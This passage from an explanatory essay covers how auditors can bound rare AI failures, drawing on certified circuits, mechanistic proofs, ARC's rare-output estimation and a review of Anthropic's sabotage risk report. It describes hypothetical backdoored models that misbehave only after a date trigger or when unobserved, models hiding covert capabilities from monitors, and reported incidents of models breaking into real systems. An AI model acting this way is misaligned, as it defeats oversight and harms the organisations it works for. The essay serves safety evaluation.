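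uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculate how many random pairs are needed to put an upper bound on a high percentile of the divergence. About 1,050 independent pairs are enough for the 99th percentile at 95% confidence, and about 31,000 for the 99.9th percentile at 99.9% confidence. Their own million pairs reused the same 2,000 prompts, so for this purpose they count them as only 1,000. No such sample bounds the worst case.

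### What a certified circuit guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee against some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured. Their procedure works with any method of finding circuits:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, and search for a circuit using the examples that remain.
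2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each part appears in the circuit.
3. Certify a part as inside the circuit if its share of these votes is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, and as outside if its share is reliably below $1-\tau$.
4. Abstain on the other parts, which in practice means leaving them out.

The guarantee covers up to $r$ edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. This number is the *certified radius*:

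$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With a threshold of 0.95 and a deletion probability of 0.9, the fraction is 5.67, so the guarantee covers five edits.

To see why, suppose someone replaces five examples. A random deletion removes all five with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%, and the search then runs on the same data as it would have without the replacements. The replacements can affect at most 41% of the votes, so a part with more than 95% of the votes keeps at least 54%, which is a majority. With six replacements, its share could fall to 48%.

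Anani and colleagues prove slightly less than they claim. They state in their theorem that a certified decision stays the same after the edits, but they prove only that the majority stays the same. If someone edited the dataset and reran the whole procedure, a part whose share had fallen from 95% to 54% would miss the threshold, and the procedure would abstain on it.

A larger radius requires deleting more data. In some of the language tests, the deletion probability was 0.99 and the dataset had 100 prompts, so each search used about one prompt on average. The method then keeps parts that appear in nearly all of these searches, which favours parts that matter on almost every prompt.

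The certified circuits were often much smaller than ordinary ones. On the task of choosing a year, a certified circuit with 1% of GPT-2 Small's connections answered every test prompt correctly, while a circuit found with EAP-IG needed 4%. The certified circuits also did well on unfamiliar inputs. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, the full classifier identified 7% correctly and the certified circuits identified 94%.

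The circuits were right on most of the photographs that the model got wrong, so they give an auditor a poor description of how the model fails. The certified circuit also outscored the model on a harder version of the IOI task with added distractions, where the circuit was right 91% of the time and the model 79%. The photograph test was very easy in one respect, because each circuit was built for one class and tested only on pictures of that class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100%.

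The certificate covers small changes to the dataset used to find the circuit. It doesn't show that the circuit will match the model on a new prompt, or that the model will answer that prompt safely. For rare failures, stability can be a drawback. Suppose an auditor discovers five prompts with a hidden trigger that makes the model fail, and adds them to the dataset. With a certified radius of five, these prompts cannot overturn the majority vote on any certified part, so a part certified as outside the circuit will stay outside even if the trigger works through it.

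## How can explained cases support a claim about all cases?

An auditor who can explain how a model produced many of its answers might reasonably spend less time on those and more on the answers nobody can explain. This uses explanations to divide the population into two strata. Let $w_E$ and $w_U$ be the shares of explained and unexplained cases, and let $R_E$ and $R_U$ be their failure rates. The overall failure rate is then

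$$R=w_ER_E+w_UR_U$$

The auditor has to decide beforehand what counts as explained. A case might qualify if it falls inside the region of a rule the auditor has checked, or if the model handles it with a mechanism the auditor has already identified. The test can't depend on whether the output was acceptable. Otherwise the auditor could call every good answer explained and every failure unexplained, and explained cases would be safe by definition.

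### What the explanations save

Suppose an auditor draws 5,000 random cases from a chatbot's traffic, finds no failures and can explain 4,900 of them. Suppose also that explained cases cannot fail. The 100 unexplained cases put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate among unexplained cases, which make up about 2% of the traffic. The bound on the overall rate is therefore 0.02 × 3%, or 6 in 10,000. But the rule of three gives the same bound for 5,000 random cases with no failures and no explanations. The explanations have not tightened the bound so far, because only 100 of the 5,000 audited cases were of the kind that can fail.

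Explanations help by showing the auditor where to look next. If the auditor spends 5,000 more audits on unexplained cases and finds no failures, that stratum has 5,100 clean cases and a failure rate of at most about 5.9 in 10,000. The bound on the overall rate falls to about 1.2 in 100,000. Another 5,000 random audits would lower it only to 3 in 10,000, which is about 25 times as high. But the auditor has to try to explain about 250,000 cases to find 5,000 unexplained ones, so the method saves work only if explaining a case takes much less work than auditing it.

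The tighter bound also depends on the premise that explained cases cannot fail. If one in 10,000 of them does fail, they add 9.8 in 100,000 to the overall failure rate, about eight times the auditor's claimed bound. The original sample would probably not reveal the mistake, because 4,900 explained cases have a 61% chance of containing no such failure.

The table gives the bound on the overall rate after the 5,000 extra audits of unexplained cases.

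| What other evidence shows about explained cases | Bound on the overall rate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| They cannot fail | 1.2 |
| At most one in a million fails | 1.3 |
| At most one in 100,000 fails | 2.2 |
| At most one in 10,000 fails | 11 |
| Nothing beyond the 4,900 clean audits | 60 |

In the last row, the bound returns to its starting value, while 5,000 random audits would have halved it to 30. To support the premise by sampling explained cases, an auditor would need about 250,000 clean audits to show that they fail at most 1.2 times in 100,000. A random sample of that size would give the same bound for the whole population without any explanations. Explanations can therefore reduce the number of audits needed only if the evidence that explained cases are safe comes from something other than clean audits of them.

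### Predictions about new cases

An explanation is more convincing if it correctly predicts cases the auditor didn't use to find it. Suppose an auditor thinks a chatbot's dosing mistakes come from a step that misreads weights in pounds. The auditor writes 1,000 new questions in pounds and 1,000 in kilograms, and predicts failures only in the first set. If 400 of the questions in pounds fail and none of the questions in kilograms do, the explanation has passed a hard test. The vague claim that the bot is "usually careful with doses" would not have predicted this difference.

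This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the clean results for kilograms still only bound the failure rate there at 0.3%. Even 100,000 correct predictions would be consistent with a failure rate of 3 in 100,000. Even if the mechanism is real, other things may also affect the answer. Similarly, a circuit can match its model's output on 99.9% of prompts and miss every failure. Circuits can also change when researchers repeat the search on a new sample, so an auditor should repeat it and check that the same cases still count as explained.

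Explanations of many cases can also reveal a shared cause. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to look for one. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to onlookers' body language.) For each picture in a class, the method makes a heat map of the pixels that counted towards the classifier's answer. It shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones, and a person inspects examples from each group.

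One image classifier's heat maps for a group of horse pictures were brightest over a line of text in the corner. This text, a source tag, appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it answered "horse" for a picture of a car when they pasted the tag onto it. The test photographs had the same tags, so a good score on them didn't reveal the shortcut.

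The model answered correctly on those tagged photographs, and an auditor could have explained every answer, but the explanation was a reason to expect failures on other pictures. So an auditor should put a case in the safe stratum only if the mechanism behind the answer can be expected to work on the rest of the stratum. Grouping cases by mechanism makes this easier to judge, because the auditor can examine a few mechanisms instead of thousands of cases. However, grouping can't reveal a mechanism that was inactive in every case the auditor collected.

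### Proofs from mechanisms

A proof could support the premise without any sampling. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using very small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. The simplest proof of such a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. Four numbers from 0 to 63 give about 16.8 million inputs, which a computer can easily check. But each extra number multiplies the number of inputs by 64, and nobody could check every prompt a chatbot might receive.

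Knowing how the model works allows a shorter proof. These models mostly attend to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof can group the inputs, for example by their largest number, and work out how much the other numbers could interfere with the output in each group. If the model is still right in the worst case, the proof covers the whole group.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of the proof and tested them on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds on accuracy. The main obstacle was what they call structureless errors. The network contains many small irregularities that look like noise, and a short proof has to assume the worst case for each one. The proof therefore adds up errors that partly cancel in practice, so the guaranteed accuracy can be much lower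 than the real accuracy.

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to networks that learned to combine any two of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, which makes 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran three times as fast as checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from proofs based on other researchers' published explanations. A plausible explanation of a network may therefore leave out too much to support a claim about all its inputs.

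A guarantee of 95% accuracy still allows one failure in 20. For a language model, a proof would also need a mathematical definition of the population and of what counts as harmful. No one has such a proof for a chatbot's safety, so an auditor can't yet use one to show that explained cases cannot fail.

### Estimating rare failures from a model's internals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, is trying to estimate failure rates from a network's structure, which would require less than a proof. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) explains the aim with an imaginary model that checks on every input whether it is 2032 yet. The model behaves exactly as its developers want when the answer is no and does something completely different when the answer is yes.

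This model could pass any number of tests before 2032. Accurate explanations of those tests would not rule out the dangerous branch, because the check came back negative in every one. An explanation that lists only the active parts of the network might not show the branch at all. In terms of the strata, every tested case could be clean and explained, and the premise would still be false.

An auditor could change the dates on some newspaper articles and run the model on them, but Hilton expects an intelligent model to detect other details that don't fit and infer that it is being tested. A more extreme case uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a string of digits that is quick to calculate but very hard to work backwards from. If a model misbehaved only on texts whose hash starts with a long run of zeros, an auditor might never find one by searching. Someone who could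 read the model's internals might still find the part that checks the hash and remove it.

ARC's approach only requires the auditor to describe a distribution of inputs in which the trigger occurs occasionally, not to produce a single convincing forgery. If nobody knows who will be president in 2032, the auditor can fill in the name and other details at random. In Hilton's example, an estimation algorithm might find that one neuron checks the president's name, two more check other details, and the model misbehaves if all three fire at once.

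Suppose each of those neurons fires on one in 1,000 of the randomised documents, independently of the others. All three then fire on one in a billion. In a sample of a million documents, each neuron would fire about 1,000 times, but the chance of seeing all three fire on the same document would be only 0.1%. An algorithm that had found the rule could get the answer by multiplying the three rates.

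An estimate of one in a billion would be far below the failure rate in the real 2032, when the three clues would appear together in nearly every recent document and the model would misbehave almost all the time. But because the estimate is above zero, developers would know that the branch exists and could choose or train a model with a much lower estimate. The auditor still has to pick a distribution that includes the trigger. When an audience member asked how anyone would find one, Hilton suggested randomising the details that are hard to fake, but that works only if somebody already suspects that the date matters.

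*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports experiments in which importance sampling did better than methods that extrapolate from a model's activations, such as Quadratic Logit Decomposition. ARC still prefers the extrapolation methods in the long run. Importance sampling has to find actual inputs that cause the failure, and training a model against those inputs is much the same as adversarial training, which developers already do. The extrapolation methods don't need such inputs, but so far they have used little of the model's structure. Hilton notes that Quadratic Logit Decomposition works only on the last hidden layer.

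The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganised its work in 2025 around the goal of outperforming random sampling, according to its *Competing with sampling*. ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that an algorithm that uses a network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. People may be unable to follow such an algorithm. *Competing with sampling* describes explanations that are written in a formal language for a program to read and that could be as large and incomprehensible as the network. Under the plan in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, developers would use such estimates to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe was acceptably small.

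The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* has since introduced a method that predicts a network's average output without running the network on any input. The method starts with the distribution of possible inputs and calculates roughly how each layer changes that distribution. It is significantly more accurate than random sampling in a simple setting, wide multilayer perceptrons with random weights and no training. Multilayer perceptrons are basic networks in which each layer feeds into the next. ARC also used the method to estimate the probability of rare outputs and to train networks.

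A random network has no learned mechanisms, such as a hidden check for the year. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction and predicts that extending it to trained networks will be much harder. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. For most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters, ARC would consider even matching random sampling a major breakthrough. GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model by current standards, is nearly 300,000 times as large as the 432-parameter model. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's returning executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet", which seems fair. The agenda can't yet support a claim about any model that people use.

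### Putting a number on confidence

An auditor without a proof or a good estimate may still have reasons to think a system is safe, and can combine them with test results. Littlewood and Strigini's calculation for aircraft software assumed an observer with no initial opinion. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues instead start from an expert's stated confidence in one claim about the failure rate, and assume the worst about everything the expert left open. Researchers who use this approach call it *conservative Bayesian inference*.

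Let $\theta$ be the expert's confidence, before testing, that the system cannot fail. The worst case puts the remaining probability, $1-\theta$, on a single failure rate $r$. After $n$ clean tests, the expected failure rate is

$$\frac{(1-\theta)\,r\,(1-r)^n}{\theta+(1-\theta)(1-r)^n}$$

If $r$ were high, the tests would almost certainly have exposed it, and if it were very low, it would hardly raise the expected failure rate. The expected rate is therefore highest when $r$ is in between, close to $1/n$. With 90% prior confidence and 10,000 clean tests, this worst-case $r$ is about 1.04 in 10,000, which gives an expected failure rate of 3.9 in a million. No other assumption about the remaining 10% would give a higher rate.

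That figure is an average of two possibilities. In this worst case, the tests raise the expert's confidence that the system cannot fail from 90% to 96%, leaving a 4% chance that it fails about once in every 9,600 inputs. For a service with a billion messages a day, the expected number of failures is 3,900 a day, but the real number would be either zero or about 104,000.

The results depend heavily on the prior. Every row of the next table assumes 10,000 clean tests. The last column gives the lowest upper limit on the system's failure rate that the expert can be at least 95% sure of, again assuming the worst.

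| Prior confidence that the system cannot fail | Expected failure rate, per million | 95% upper bound, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 | 514 |
| 50% | 28 | 294 |
| 90% | 3.9 | 75 |
| 99% | 0.37 | 0 |

The rule of three gives an upper bound of 300 per million for the same tests, though its 95% describes how often such bounds hold over many audits. With 90% prior confidence, the expected rate is nearly 80 times lower than that bound, but the 95% upper bound is only four times lower. An auditor who reports only the expected rate will make the tests look more reassuring than they are.

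Raising the prior from 50% to 99% lowers the expected rate by a factor of 75. An expert who stayed at 50% would need 750,000 clean tests to get the same reduction. In the bottom row, the upper bound is zero before any tests because the expert was already more than 95% sure that the system couldn't fail. If the expert has no prior confidence, the method gives no useful bound, since it can't exclude a system that nearly always fails but passed 10,000 tests through extreme luck.

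Taken literally, "cannot fail" is false for many language models, because a model that picks its words at random from its whole vocabulary gives every possible answer some probability. An expert could instead be 90% confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion, and a rate that low would add only about one in a billion to the expected rate. The remaining doubt matters far more. Before any tests, being 99% sure that a failure rate is below one in 100,000 only shows that the expected rate is at most about 1%, because the other 1% of probability could belong to a system that always fails.

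The same method applies to the explained cases in the earlier example. If the auditor is 90% confident that these cases cannot fail, 4,900 clean cases give an expected failure rate of about 8 in a million for that stratum, with a 95% upper bound of about 150 in a million. That is well above the bound of 12 in a million that the auditor claimed for the whole population when they were treating it as certain that explained cases cannot fail.

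A figure like 90% is hard to justify. A developer could cite earlier models from a similar training process that seemed safe, but it would need many of them. If five such models were safe, the share of unsafe models that the process produces could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Bounding that share at 10% would take 29 safe models, and the developer would have to know that each one was safe. How the training works can also give reasons to expect safety, but turning those reasons into a probability is a matter of judgement.

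### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic makes an argument of this kind about its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers whether a model with wide access to an organisation's systems might sabotage the organisation's work, for example by altering the results of safety research. The report covers Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model, and concludes that the risk is low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines an earlier version of the argument, in which Anthropic called the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low but not negligible.

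The August argument divides up the risk much as an auditor divides a population. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an independent summary, most of it concerns unintended misalignment. Anthropic splits this into misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that is *pervasive*, and unknown misalignment that is *context-dependent*. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment needs conditions so narrow that tests might miss them. The risk from each group is the probability that such misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

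Hilton's model that waits for 2032 would belong in the context-dependent group, where Anthropic's evidence is weakest. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that its case against such misalignment was "somewhat weaker" and depended more on exactly which scenarios it had tested. In the August report, Anthropic calls unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but for the context-dependent kind it claims only that the expected harm is low. It also lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

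The February report shows how the inference from audited cases works. Anthropic first gives reasons to think dangerous goals were unlikely, even before testing. Earlier models with similar training had been in wide use without clear warning signs, and researchers who deliberately trained misaligned models found it hard to make the misalignment both consistent and subtle. Tests and interpretability work on the new model then found no evidence of such goals. Finally, Anthropic argues that the model very probably couldn't have hidden them from those tests. The three steps correspond to a prior, a clean result and an estimate of the search's power, though Anthropic gives no numbers for them. It also says the argument from earlier models can't show in advance that all its future models will be safe.

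In August the estimate of power became the central claim, which was that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Such capabilities would let a model deliberately undermine the oversight developers rely on. Anthropic's evidence is that its models do badly at tasks such as disguising what they are doing and reasoning without writing the steps down. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that many of the later claims treat an absence of evidence as evidence of absence, which is reasonable only if the models couldn't have hidden the evidence. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that it may have underestimated these abilities.

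Another part of the argument is that a model that wanted to cause serious harm would probably have to try many times, that some attempts would happen where Anthropic was monitoring, and that Anthropic would catch at least one. If each of 30 attempts had an independent 10% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one would be 96%. But a model that acted only when it expected nobody to be watching could make all 30 attempts without much more risk than making one.

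A search of Anthropic's records gives some evidence of how well the company notices problems. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access by mistake, and found three cases in which a model had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident from January.

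Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but if they were a random sample of such incidents, the search's true catch rate could still be as low as 47% at 95% confidence. The result is also weak evidence about sabotage that involves no internet access, since the first scan would have been unlikely to pick it out.

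In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) questions Anthropic's confidence that it would notice misbehaviour, because it discovered the July break-ins only through a retrospective review started after events at OpenAI. He also objects to the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment, because the context could be that the model is confident it isn't in a test. Such a model could misbehave across most of its real use while looking safe in every audit. Mowshowitz still agrees that severe pervasive misalignment would probably have come to light, and accepts an overall rating of low.

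The risk report also lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and gives reasons why each is unlikely or preventable. Mowshowitz argues that this would be strong evidence about other dangers only if the eight were like a held-out test set, meaning that Anthropic hadn't designed its defences with them in mind. This is a good objection, because a developer who has prepared for eight known dangers can't use that success to estimate how well it would handle a ninth, just as an auditor can't test an explanation on the cases that produced it.

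METR reached the same overall rating for a different reason. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

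The review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed no conclusions before publication.

Anthropic's argument depends partly on the claim that dangerous misalignment is rare or absent, which it has to infer from the cases it examined. METR's agreement depends more on how much harm a misaligned model could do. A model that can't carry out complicated sabotage can't do so on untested inputs either, so this argument covers rare triggers as well as common ones. But evaluators also measure capabilities on a sample of tasks, and they may underestimate what a model can do. The argument also weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic warns that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.
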